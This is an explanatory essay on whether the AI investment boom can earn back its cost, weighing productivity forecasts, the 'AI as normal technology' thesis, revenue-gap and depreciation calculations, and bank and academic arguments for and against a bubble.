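These are good objections to treating 0.66 percent as a forecast of everything AI might do, but they don't lead to a better estimate. Aghion and Bunel left research out of their estimate too, and warned that a list of millions of possible new materials is of little use until someone tests them in a laboratory. Acemoglu made his judgment about science in 2024, and it depends more than any other part of his argument on how good the models become.

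The gains from new products are even harder to estimate, because nobody can measure the cost saving on something that doesn't exist yet. Acemoglu adds that some of these products will do harm. Using an experiment on what students would pay to get everyone off social media, he sketches a case in which manipulative uses of AI bring in revenue for investors and add 2 percent to GDP, but leave people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent.

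### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because an improvement has to pass through four stages before it has much effect.

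The first stage is invention, which produces a method such as the language model. Developers then turn the method into an application, such as a coding agent. Adoption follows, as individuals and firms try the product and learn what it is good for. Diffusion is the last and slowest stage, because firms and professions have to reorganize around the new tool and laws have to change. Narayanan speculates that in software, this reorganization might mean that companies write programs for their own needs instead of buying them from software firms.

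Each stage is slowed by different factors, and the main one between invention and application is reliability. An agent that scores 70 percent on a test might always succeed on the same 70 percent of tasks, in which case a firm can use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any of them, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan reported that accuracy had risen sharply over about two years of models, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

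The task AI speeds up may also be a small part of the job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If an agent makes the coding ten times faster and nothing else changes, the whole job takes 70 percent as long, so the engineer becomes about 1.4 times as productive.

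In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that people can have access to AI well before they change how they work. They were replying to optimists, who say people have taken up AI faster than almost any earlier product because ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Signing up takes a minute, but reorganizing work takes longer than two months. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on a given day.

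#### What they have changed

Their view of the technology has changed considerably. In the September 2025 guide, they thought AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, though they conceded in a footnote that achieving this would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. They also admitted that instant access to new features had probably made diffusion slightly faster. By May 2026, in the abstract for a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Narayanan called the automation of most cognitive labor a possibility "worth taking seriously". Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him as saying that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough.

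In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization whose work will include measuring progress toward AI self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still say that the speed of human and organizational change will set the pace.

This makes the thesis hard to test. Its authors say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how much anyone believes it. That is consistent, but it means that only evidence about how organizations change can count against the thesis, and they expect that change to take decades. Their one short-term prediction is that the world of 2027 will look pretty much like the world of 2025.

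The most serious objection is that AI, unlike an electric motor, may be able to redesign the workplace that adopts it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the argument that very capable systems could learn on the job, adapt to each organization and solve the problems that slow their own adoption. Narayanan replies that many of the delays arise outside the computer. Testing a new medical treatment, for example, often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, however clever its inventor. He is surely right about medicine, but it is less obvious that an accounting firm faces delays of that kind, apart from its own habits and the rules on who may sign the accounts.

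### The dynamo and the J-curve

The argument draws on the history of factory electrification, which the economist Paul David described in 1990 and Aghion and Bunel summarize. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long shaft running through the building. Belts connected the machines to the shaft, so similar machines had to stand side by side along it. When electric power arrived, owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft, and gained very little. The gains came in the 1910s, once small motors allowed each machine to run on its own and owners could arrange machines in the order of the work. The change took about 30 years by Aghion and Bunel's count and 40 by Narayanan's.

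The factory analogy shows that a long delay is possible, but it doesn't establish when the delay began, so writers who use it reach different forecasts. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when machine learning gained ground, and conclude that the gains should appear within a few years. Narayanan said in July 2026 that the reorganization of work had not really begun even in software, and that it would take a couple of decades.

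Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson formalized this delay in 2021 as the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units, and it moves ten of them to retraining staff and redesigning procedures around a new technology. Output falls to 90 with the same number of workers, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The ten have produced a better way of working, but statisticians mostly don't count that as output. When the new procedures start to pay off, output might rise to 120, and the statistics then show a gain that came partly from work done years earlier.

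Acemoglu cites this work as another reason his estimate may be too high, along with an older paper by Greenwood and Yorukoglu that predicted a flat stretch of at least 20 years for digital technologies. Optimists also cite the J-curve, to argue that weak productivity statistics are no cause for worry. But productivity figures could be flat now whether or not the technology will eventually raise productivity, so the curve is a poor defense of the spending unless someone can show that firms are making the hidden investment.

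### How investors can lose on a technology that works

The economist Tyler Cowen calls AI the best hope for avoiding a fiscal crisis, but he expects human bottlenecks to keep it from raising growth beyond about 2.5 percent a year, up from 2 percent, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). After thirty years, output would be about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. That is a large gain for a country, but it may come too late for investors in the first data centers.

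To earn 8 percent a year on $100 of servers that last five years, an investor needs about $25 a year in income. If the servers earn nothing for the first two years and the full $25 a year after that, their income is worth only about $55 today, a loss of 45 percent. The same delay would cost the owner of a railroad that lasts fifty years only about 15 percent. Data centers contain some long-lived parts, such as the building and the grid connection, but servers are the largest cost.

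Debt and fixed contracts make it harder for companies to wait for slow gains. Anthropic has to pay for the computing power it has ordered whether or not its customers have reorganized their work. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes how American railroad companies borrowed heavily to build new lines in the 19th century. When they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted, many went bankrupt and the panic of 1873 followed, although the railroads later proved enormously useful.

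AI could still sell quickly even if it diffuses slowly. Factory owners bought electric generators for decades before they learned to use them well, and firms today may pay for AI long before it makes them more productive. AI companies could therefore make money even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but any revenue that depends on reorganized work would come late, and firms that buy AI expecting quick savings may cut back when the savings don't appear.

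Even if AI spread quickly, the companies building it would not be guaranteed a profit, because the benefit may go to their customers. EconoFact calls this a "profitability bust". If rival models become interchangeable, competition would push their price down toward the cost of running them. Companies that use AI and the wider economy would then do well, while the businesses that built the models and data centers would shrink or merge.

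## The case that the spending cannot be earned back

Financial sceptics add up the cost of the chips and data centers, calculate how much customers would have to pay for the owners to make a profit, and question whether customers will pay that much. Several investors and banks made this calculation between 2023 and 2025. Their figures ranged from $200 billion to $650 billion, but they measured different things, and some are easy to misread.

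### From $200 billion to $600 billion

David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published a well-known early version of this calculation in September 2023. *AI's $200B Question* (Cahn, 2023) starts from Nvidia's sales of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing), which were heading for $50 billion a year. Cahn estimated that every dollar spent on a GPU requires about another dollar to run it in a data center, bringing the total to $100 billion. He assumed a 50 percent margin for the companies that use the computing power, such as startups selling AI products, so they would have to charge their customers $200 billion.

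*revenue needed = chip sales × 2 × 2*

This includes no profit for the cloud company that owns the data center, so the true requirement would be higher.

Cahn then estimated the revenue. OpenAI was reportedly earning $1 billion a year, and Microsoft expected $10 billion. He assumed $10 billion each for Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for six other companies, including Tesla and Tencent. He called these "dummy assumptions" and meant them to be generous. All these figures add up to about $71 billion, which left a shortfall of more than $125 billion.

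By June 2024, when Cahn published *AI's $600B Question*, Nvidia's expected sales had tripled to about $150 billion a year, so the same two doublings put the revenue needed to earn back the spending at $600 billion. He now estimated the shortfall at $500 billion. OpenAI's revenue had more than doubled to $3.4 billion, but no other startup was close. Some readers had objected to the first doubling, and he answered that Nvidia had used the same ratio in a presentation to analysts.

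Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the rival firm Andreessen Horowitz, had denied there was a hole. According to Ben's Bites' *a16z investor*, he argued that AI would become part of every product that contains software, so $50 billion of chips was small next to the $5 trillion the world spends on information technology each year. Cahn's $200 billion would be 4 percent of that spending. Customers could therefore afford that amount, but they might not choose to spend it on AI.

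A bigger problem with Cahn's sum is that it compares lifetime revenue with annual revenue. The $200 billion is what one year's chips have to earn over their whole lives, as he said himself. If the chips last five years, they need to bring in $40 billion a year. The comparison becomes fair only when Nvidia has sold $50 billion of chips five years in a row, because then five batches are running at once and each needs to earn $40 billion a year. A $50 billion batch followed by a $150 billion batch would together need to earn $160 billion a year, which is about a quarter of the 2024 headline figure but was still far more than anyone could show AI was earning.

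Cahn never thought AI was useless. He expected a glut of chips to make computing cheap, which would hurt investors and help startups. In *AI in 2026*, his outlook for that year, he predicted that data centers and AGI would both be delayed but that people would adopt AI faster.

### "What $1tn problem will AI solve?"

Jim Covello, the head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, doubted the product as well as the spending. Nathan and Grimberg (2024) interviewed him, Acemoglu and several optimists for *Gen AI*, a report the bank published in June 2024. Goldman estimated that the AI buildout would cost over $1 trillion in the following several years, and Covello asked what problem was big enough to justify it.

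Covello thought the common comparison between AI and the early internet weakened the case for AI. Amazon could undercut Barnes & Noble from the start because it had no shops to pay for, whereas AI companies were proposing to replace low-wage work with extremely expensive machines. His own department had found that AI could update the historical data in its company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost.

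Covello rejected the common reply that new technology gets cheaper, calling it "revisionist history". He said computer chips became cheap because competitors such as Advanced Micro Devices forced Intel to keep cutting costs, whereas Nvidia had no comparable rival. He also pointed to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Over twenty years, the price of its machines had risen from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions in some cases.

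This is the weakest part of his argument. The cost of an answer depends on the model and the software as well as the chip, so it can fall sharply even if Nvidia's prices stay high. His factor of six came from one task using early 2024 models, and a price cut of five-sixths would eliminate it.

His colleagues Kash Rangan and Eric Sheridan disagreed with him in the same report, though neither could yet name the application that would pay for the spending. Sheridan said that cloud companies were spending a little over 30 percent of their cloud revenue on capital expenditure, and that spending relative to revenue across the technology industry was similar to that in earlier investment cycles. Rangan added that rich, established companies were leading this cycle, unlike the one in the late 1990s.

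Covello guessed that investors might start to lose enthusiasm if important uses did not appear within 12 to 18 months, or by the end of 2025. He also advised them to keep their shares in chipmakers, utilities and hyperscalers in the meantime, because bubbles can take a long time to burst. The advice held up better than the guess, since Nvidia's shares reached new highs in 2025. In June 2026 he was still asking when the money would arrive, according to Lichtenberg's *At some point you've got to make money* (2026).

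### $35 a month from every iPhone user

In November 2025, JPMorgan analysts calculated that earning a 10 percent return on the AI investments they expected through 2030 would require about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. They said this was equivalent to $34.72 a month from every iPhone user. J.P. Morgan Asset Management, part of the same group, repeated the figure in January 2026 and called it possibly feasible but "a high bar".

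The comparison with iPhones misleadingly makes $650 billion sound absurd, because nobody proposes to collect it that way. Much of it would come from companies and advertisers, and it is only about 0.6 percent of world output.

If anything, the figure of $650 billion in annual revenue looks low. JPMorgan expected the investments to total $5.1 trillion and later raised that estimate to $5.5 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). A 10 percent return on $5.1 trillion is $510 billion a year, which leaves $140 billion of the revenue for electricity, staff and replacing old equipment. That might be enough for long-lived assets such as a railroad, but chips last only a few years, and their owner has to keep buying new ones for the revenue to continue. The calculation works only if most of the money goes into longer-lived assets, or if replacements count as a separate expense.

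JPMorgan's analysts most feared a repeat of the fiber-optic boom, when revenue grew too slowly to justify further investment.

### What the equipment has to earn each year

Cahn's timing problem comes back whenever someone sets one year's capital expenditure beside the same year's revenue and calls the difference a loss. The proper sum turns the cost into a yearly one, as Epoch AI did for a single data center. It works like a mortgage, with equal payments that return the original cost and also pay the required return on whatever is still outstanding:

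*cash needed each year = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))*

Here *r* is the yearly return and *n* is the number of years the equipment earns money. Suppose a company buys $600 billion of equipment, wants a 10 percent return and expects five years of use. (Cahn's $600 billion was revenue, not the cost of equipment.) The company needs to earn 600 × 0.1 / (1 − 1.1^(−5)), or about $158 billion a year. In the first year, $60 billion of that is the return and $98 billion recovers part of the cost. The return shrinks each year as the unrecovered cost falls, and after five years the company has recovered the full $600 billion and earned its 10 percent return.

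The $158 billion is cash left over after electricity, staff and other running costs. If those costs take half of revenue, a cash margin of 50 percent, customers have to pay about $317 billion a year. With only three years of use, the company needs $241 billion of cash and $483 billion of revenue a year.

| Years of use | Cash needed per year | Revenue needed per year at a 50% cash margin |
|---|---|---|
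| 2 | $346 billion | $691 billion |
| 3 | $241 billion | $483 billion |
| 4 | $189 billion | $379 billion |
| 5 | $158 billion | $317 billion |
| 6 | $138 billion | $276 billion |

Comparing each year's spending with that year's revenue makes a boom look worse than it is in the early years and better than it is later on. With $600 billion of spending and $317 billion of revenue in the first year, the company is exactly on course for its 10 percent return, even though the comparison suggests an enormous loss. If it goes on spending $600 billion every year, by the fifth year it has five batches of equipment to pay for and needs nearly $1.6 trillion of revenue. Revenue of $600 billion would match that year's spending but still be almost $1 trillion too low.

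A higher margin also lowers the five-year requirement, from $317 billion at 50 percent to $226 billion at 70 percent. All these figures assume that the equipment earns a steady income from the first day.

### How long a chip lasts

Using chips for three years instead of five adds about half to the bill. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, accused big technology companies of overstating how long their chips stay valuable.

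His accusation concerns depreciation, the spreading of an asset's cost over its expected life. If a company spreads the cost of $600 billion of chips over three years, it deducts $200 billion a year from its profits. Over six years, it deducts $100 billion a year. The longer schedule makes reported profit $100 billion higher in each of the first three years and $100 billion lower in each of the next three, though the company paid the same price for the chips. If the chips turn out to be worthless after three years, it must write off the remaining $300 billion at once, and shareholders learn that the earlier profits were too high.

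Burry estimated that companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Roytburg's *The 'Big Short' investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (2025). He thought this would inflate reported profits by 26.9 percent at Oracle and 20.8 percent at Meta, and he called the practice one of the most common frauds of the modern era.

The companies had lengthened their depreciation schedules. According to a list quoted in DSHR's Blog (2025), Microsoft moved from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. Amazon and Oracle went from five to six in 2024, and Meta from five to five and a half in January 2025. Meta's change added nearly $2 billion to its net income in nine months, according to a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2025) republished. The column also gives an innocent explanation, which is that companies began lengthening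 schedules around 2020, before the AI boom, when chips were improving more slowly and engineers had found ways to keep servers running longer.

The best evidence for Burry's side comes from Amazon. In January 2025 it cut the assumed useful life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years back to five, which it expected to reduce that year's operating income by about $700 million, as Data Center Dynamics reported. It also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in a single quarter. Amazon told investors that it made both decisions because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI.

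#### The replies

Meta did not respond to Roytburg's request for comment, and Oracle declined to comment. Nvidia, whose sales depend on customers believing that its chips last, sent analysts a point-by-point rebuttal. Reuters' *Nvidia rebuts critics in memo to analysts amid pushback campaign* (2025) describes the rebuttal as part of a wider campaign against the company's critics. According to The American Bazaar, Nvidia said that customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because the chips stay useful for that long.

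Nvidia's main example was the A100, a chip it launched in 2020. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts that A100s shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization" (quoted in Stocktwits' *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt*), although none can have been quite that old. Amin Vahdat, Google's head of AI infrastructure, said the same of Google's seven- and eight-year-old custom chips. Owners can move older chips from training frontier models to less demanding work, such as answering routine questions.

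Burry replied that the survival of old chips was beside the point because he was worried about newer ones becoming obsolete between 2026 and 2028 (Briefly's *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry says Nvidia's memo was 'disappointing'*). His worry has some basis, because Nvidia had gone from releasing a new generation every two years to releasing one every year. Its chief executive had joked in March 2025 that once the next generation was shipping, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the current generation. Burry was also betting against Nvidia's shares, so both sides had a financial interest in the dispute.

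Full utilization is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the $600 billion of equipment runs at full capacity for five years, but the cash it earns falls by 30 percent a year as better chips appear. To earn a 10 percent annual return, the owner needs about $268 billion of cash in the first year. That is more than the $241 billion a year needed from equipment that earns a steady income for three years and then stops working.

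CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, gave a better answer because it addressed price. It rented out some of its H100s, chips from 2022, at 95 percent of the original rate after their contract ended, according to Friedman in *Buy the Rumor; Sell the News*. But that was one contract, and the Bloomberg column reported that rents for A100s and chips of the H100's generation had slumped as shortages eased.

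Even companies in the same business disagreed about how long GPUs stay useful. CoreWeave depreciated its GPUs over six years and its Dutch rival Nebius over four, while Scaleway in Paris considered three years more realistic. Richard Jarc, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, estimated the economic life of the latest chips at one or two years. He argued that older chips were in demand only because a few companies were subsidizing computing for their users.

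A chip can also lose value before it earns anything. Jim Morrow, founder of the investment firm Callodine Capital, said that finished data centers in California and Virginia were idle because they had no grid connection yet. He estimated that $35 billion of GPUs without power lose about $1 billion in value a month, which implies a life of about three years.

The Economist estimated in September 2025 that a three-year depreciation schedule would lower the combined annual pre-tax profits of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle by $26 billion, or about 8 percent. Burry's figure is equivalent to nearly $59 billion a year, but it covers later years, when companies would own far more equipment. An 8 percent overstatement is serious, though these companies could survive it. Better accounting would reveal a short chip life sooner, but whether the spending is earned back depends on how long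 the chips actually last.

### Competition could take the profit

These calculations show how much owners need to charge, but competition may keep prices below that. In his second essay, Cahn contrasted GPUs with railroads. The owner of the tracks between San Francisco and Los Angeles probably has few rivals, so it can set its own prices. Companies that rent out GPUs all sell much the same thing by the hour, and new ones kept entering the business. Cahn thought they were more like airlines, which spend heavily on planes but very little to carry one more passenger, so competition tends to eliminate their profits.

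The owner of the $600 billion of equipment spends half of its $317 billion a year in revenue on running costs and pays the other half to investors. If there is too much capacity, the owner will accept any price that covers the running costs, because turning the machines off won't bring back what they cost. Competition can therefore push revenue down to $158 billion, which leaves nothing for investors even if the data center is full and its customers are happy.

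However, owners would have to sell computing at running cost only if there were a glut. Cahn thought in June 2024 that the GPU shortage was almost over, but according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, Google and Meta still expected in late 2025 that supply would be very tight through 2026. Cahn also acknowledged that the older cloud business, which rents out ordinary processors, had become an oligopoly. If the same happens to AI computing, the owners may keep their margins.

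Labs face the same pressure if their models become interchangeable. Some developers let anyone download and run their models, as DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025. A lab can charge more while its model is clearly better than the rest, but it has to keep paying for new training runs to stay ahead.

Covello applied the argument to the firms that use AI. If one company cuts its costs with AI, its competitors can too, and the savings "just get arbitraged away" in lower prices. That is a good reason not to expect AI to raise the profits of insurers, for example, but they would still have to pay for it to keep up with rivals that had used it to cut their costs.

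Covello and Cahn can't both be entirely right. Covello expected AI to stay expensive because Nvidia has no serious rival, while Cahn expected computing to become cheap because too many companies rent it out. Data center owners could face both problems, paying monopoly prices for chips and selling in a crowded market. But if computing does become cheap, Covello's main complaint, that AI costs more than the work it replaces, no longer holds.

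### The harshest critics

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, had been warning of a bubble since March 2024. Zitron (2024), in *Pop Culture*, called the Goldman report some of the most damning writing on generative AI he had ever seen. That description fits the interview with Covello, but the report also included colleagues who expected the spending to pay off.

By October 2025 Zitron was arguing that big technology companies needed $2 trillion of AI revenue by 2030 or they would have wasted their money. If that is a total for five years, it averages $400 billion a year, less than JPMorgan's figure. On that reading, he and the bank disagree less about how much revenue is needed than about whether customers will pay that much.

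In *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (*American Affairs*, spring 2026), Hubert Horan, who has written about Uber's losses since 2016, draws on Zitron's work and treats OpenAI as a test of the whole industry. OpenAI spent $2.25 for every dollar of revenue in 2024. Only 3 percent of the people using ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot paid anything, and Horan expects demand to fall if businesses ever have to pay the full cost of their queries. Google's and Amazon's costs per customer fell as they grew, but Horan sees no sign of this with language models.

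OpenAI's forecasts from mid-2025 showed $113 billion of losses through 2028, followed by a profit margin of 19 percent in 2030. Horan concludes that the company must be counting on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about 2028, and he believes language models cannot lead to it. But his conclusion doesn't follow from the forecast, in which revenue doubles between 2028 and 2030 while costs grow by less than 10 percent a year. OpenAI could achieve this by finding many more paying customers and holding down its spending on training, though that would be hard.

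The essay is also careless in places. Horan presents The Economist's $26 billion as an actual overstatement of profits, when it was an estimate of what would happen under a three-year schedule. He also writes that data center investment is a larger part of US GDP than all consumer spending, which is false, since consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP.

Horan's most distinctive claim is that investors "deliberately engineered" the bubble so that they could sell their shares before anyone asked to see a working business. His precedent is Uber, which lost $33 billion from 2010 to 2022 and in 2016 charged passengers only 56 percent of what their rides cost. He offers little direct evidence of what AI investors intended, and many of the biggest spenders are companies using their own profits. Uber also began to generate cash in 2023, which Horan attributes to driving out competitors, then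 raising fares and cutting drivers' pay. AI investors might get their money back if AI companies could do the same, but those companies would first have to drive out rivals that include some of the richest companies in the world.

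## The case that the spending is justified

Defenders of the spending make three different arguments. Many bankers deny that there is a bubble, because AI companies earn real profits and their shares are cheaper relative to those profits than technology shares were in 2000. Some economists argue that prices can rise sharply and then collapse without anyone having been foolish. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, accepts that there is a bubble but expects it to do more good than harm. Investors can still lose their money in a bubble that leaves everyone else better off.

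### Real profits and full data centers

In October 2025, US Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell called the 1990s dot-coms "ideas rather than companies" (Fortune, 2025). Today's highly valued companies, he said, "actually have earnings". He also said he didn't know how their investments would work out, according to *Powell says that, unlike the dotcom boom, AI spending isn’t a bubble* (Roytburg, 2025). Powell was right about the earnings, but Alphabet and Meta make most of theirs from advertising. Those profits mean the companies could survive losses on AI, but they aren't evidence that the investment will be profitable.

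In *Why Global Stocks Are Not Yet in a Bubble* (2025), Peter Oppenheimer, the chief global equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, attributed the rise in technology shares mostly to growing profits. Most of the big companies were also paying for their investment out of their own cash. But he saw "signs of excess" because newly listed US shares were rising by an average of 30 percent on their first day, the most since the late 1990s.

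J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Is AI a bubble?*, with data to December 2025, checks for five features of past bubbles: overbuilding for a supposed new era, easy credit, rising debt with looser lending standards, prices that rise faster than cash flows, and a growing number of speculators. On overbuilding, it found that only 1.6 percent of data center space was vacant and that tenants had already leased three-quarters of the capacity under construction. On prices, it compared Nvidia with Cisco, which sold much of the internet's equipment. Cisco's share price rose 40-fold between 1995 and 2000 while its earnings rose eightfold, so investors were paying five times as much for each dollar of earnings. Nvidia's share price rose 14-fold in five years while its earnings rose 20-fold, so investors were paying 30 percent less for each dollar of earnings. The bank found some speculative excess in private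 companies and new listings, and concluded that a bubble was more likely to form later than to be at its height already.

valley.town's *Momentum Around AI Adoption Is building* (2025) summarizes two other measures that Morgan Stanley used. The median large US company's free cash flow yield (the cash left after its investments, divided by its market value) was nearly three times as high as in 2000. The S&P 500's price-earnings ratio (share price divided by yearly earnings per share), adjusted for profit margins, was about 35 percent below its dot-com peak. Analysts usually make this adjustment by dividing the ratio by the margin, which counts profit twice. If a company doubles its profit on the same sales and its share price doesn't change, its price-earnings ratio halves, but the adjusted ratio falls by three-quarters. If competition later pushes margins down, the measure will have made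 shares look cheaper than they were.

The Next Web's *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not*, from the first half of 2026, adds figures for both sides.

| Measure | Dot-com era or earlier booms | AI boom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of technology shares / forecast earnings | 50 | about 30 | The Next Web |
| Price of the S&P 500 / average earnings over ten years | 44 | 38 to 40 | The Next Web |
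| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | 27% | 36% to 40% | The Next Web |
| Five-year rise of the main equipment maker | Cisco: price 40-fold, earnings 8-fold | Nvidia: price 14-fold, earnings 20-fold | J.P. Morgan Private Bank |
| Investment as a share of US GDP | 2% to 5% | under 1% (2025) | Roytburg |

The last row, an estimate by Goldman Sachs economists, is out of date. The $740 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026 is more than 2 percent of US GDP, although some of it will be spent abroad or on things that have little to do with AI. The ten-year ratio supports defenders of the spending least, because it has been higher only once in 155 years. It smooths out temporary booms in profit, but it also looks too high when profits have grown for good reasons.

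#### Whether the profits will last

A low price-earnings ratio is reassuring only if the earnings last, and the AI boom itself produces some of them. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 of servers, of which $60 is profit for the chipmaker. The chipmaker books the $60 at once, while the cloud company deducts $20 a year for five years. Their combined profits rise by $40 in the first year, even if no customer has paid to use the servers. If the cloud company buys the same amount every year, this gain falls to zero by the third year. By the fifth, combined profits are $40 lower than they would have been without the servers, unless customers are paying by then.

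Fortune (2026) reported in April that Nvidia's share price had fallen from over 30 times forecast earnings to about 20 while its profits kept growing. David Royal, chief investment officer at the financial company Thrivent, thought a bubble might already have deflated without anyone noticing. Oppenheimer's team at Goldman was warier by August. Relative to forecast earnings, shares in the five largest US companies cost barely more than the rest of the S&P 500. The growth implied by technology share prices was still below its dot-com peak, but the sector's ten-year rate of earnings growth had risen well above its 2000 peak. The team saw no valuation bubble in technology but thought "there may be an earnings bubble", according to Investing.com's *Goldman: The real AI risk is an earnings bubble* (2026).

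Economists working with the Minneapolis Fed found that the free cash flow yield of US companies had fallen sharply since 2023, though it was still close to its average since the Second World War. One of them, Jonathan Heathcote, linked the timing of the fall to data center investment (Horwich 2026, *From price-to-earnings to “free cash flow”*).

Banks that make these arguments may have a conflict of interest. Phillips points out in *Goldman Sachs on bubble speculation* that banks sell securities, and that analysts who predict bubbles tend not to keep their jobs for long. Some still speak up, including Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley's wealth management business, who told Fortune that she was "very concerned" about bubble-like conditions around AI.

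### Enough for the data centers, perhaps too little for the shares

Two teams at Goldman Sachs drew seemingly contradictory conclusions from the same estimate. The bank estimated that generative AI would earn owners of capital in the US income worth $8 trillion today, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. Joseph Briggs and his colleagues concluded that this was enough to justify companies' planned investment. But Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang calculated that companies linked to AI had gained more than $19 trillion in market value since November 2022, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*.

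Both teams could be right, because data centers can earn back their cost even if their owners' shares are overpriced. Wilson and Chang warned of a "fallacy of aggregation", in which investors in a chip designer, a lab and a cloud company may each have a plausible forecast, but the three companies can't all collect the same dollar of profit. The comparison is rough because the $8 trillion covers only the US, while the companies sell worldwide, and because some of their gains have other causes. However, chipmakers and private labs had together already gained more than $8 trillion, and their gains are easier to attribute to AI.

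Goldman's $8 trillion estimate depends on AI adding about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, which would eventually raise US GDP by about 15 percent. Acemoglu's estimate was 0.66 percent. If the benefit to owners shrank in proportion, it would be about $350 billion, less than half of what four companies plan to spend in 2026. So anyone who uses Goldman's figure to defend the spending has to reject Acemoglu's.

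Morgan Stanley forecast that AI software would bring in $1.1 trillion of revenue worldwide by 2028 (quoted in Oninvest's *Morgan Stanley expects $1.1 trillion in AI revenue in 2028*). That is well above the $650 billion a year that JPMorgan's analysts thought investors needed, and far above what AI companies were earning in 2026.

### Paying for a long shot

An investment that will probably fail can still be a good one. Suppose a new technology has a 5 percent chance of working. A trial costs $1 million and reveals whether it does. If it does, a company can spend $100 million to build it at full scale and earn income worth $150 million, a gain of $50 million. The trial is worth paying for:

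*0.05 × $50 million − $1 million = $1.5 million*

Nineteen times out of twenty, the investors lose their $1 million and look foolish. If the technology were even riskier, with half the chance of success but twice the income, the average income would be the same, but the value of the trial would rise to 0.025 × $200 million − $1 million, or $4 million. Investors can abandon the technology if the trial fails, so a wider spread of outcomes adds little to their losses and a lot to their potential gains.

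Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a model of a whole economy on this idea. When a new technology appears, nobody knows whether it will raise or lower productivity. A few small firms try it while everyone else keeps the old technology and watches. After eight years, the rest of the economy switches if the expected gain is large enough to justify the risk and the cost of converting. With the numbers Pástor and Veronesi chose, the chance at the start that the economy will eventually switch is only about 2 percent.

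Uncertainty raises the share prices of the small firms at first, because growth compounds. An investment that grows 5 percent a year for 20 years ends up 2.7 times as large. If it is equally likely to grow 0 percent or 10 percent a year, it ends up 3.9 times as large on average. Investors can spread their money over many such firms, so the risk that any one will fail matters little to them.

If the technology does well, two things happen to prices. Expected profits rise, which pushes prices up. But it also becomes likelier that the whole economy will depend on the technology, and then investors can no longer avoid the risk by spreading their money. They demand a higher return, which pushes prices down. In the model, uncertainty changes the logarithm of a small firm's price, relative to its capital, by

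*½ × A² × σ²* while there is no chance of general adoption, and

*½ × A² × (1 − 2γ) × σ²* once the whole economy has switched.

Here σ measures the uncertainty about productivity, A grows with the number of years left for gains to compound, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. Pástor and Veronesi set γ at 4, which makes the factor in brackets −7. As a result, uncertainty that used to raise the price now lowers it a great deal.

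The formula for an asset with steadily growing income illustrates the result. If an asset will earn $1 next year and investors require an 8 percent return, good news that raises its expected growth from 3 to 5 percent lifts its price from $20 to $33. When the technology then spreads and investors require 11 percent, the price falls by half to 1 / (0.11 − 0.05), or about $17, even though the technology succeeded and nobody made a mistake.

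Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of this economy. On average, investors earned the return they had expected. The rise and fall appeared when Pástor and Veronesi picked out the few histories in which the technology took over, as historians do when they study railroads or the internet. Nobody could have predicted the fall, because nobody knew in advance which technologies would take over.

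In a version of the model timed to match the internet boom, the value of the new firms rose fivefold and then halved. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell further than that, quadrupling between 1996 and March 2000 and then dropping back to its 1996 level by October 2002. Other evidence fits the model better. The Nasdaq became about twice as sensitive to movements in the rest of the market between 1997 and 2002, as the model predicts when a risk spreads to the whole economy. US productivity growth then rose from 1 percent a year in 2002 to 2.5 percent in 2004. American railroad shares followed a similar pattern before falling in 1857, around the time the railroads were expanding beyond the Mississippi.

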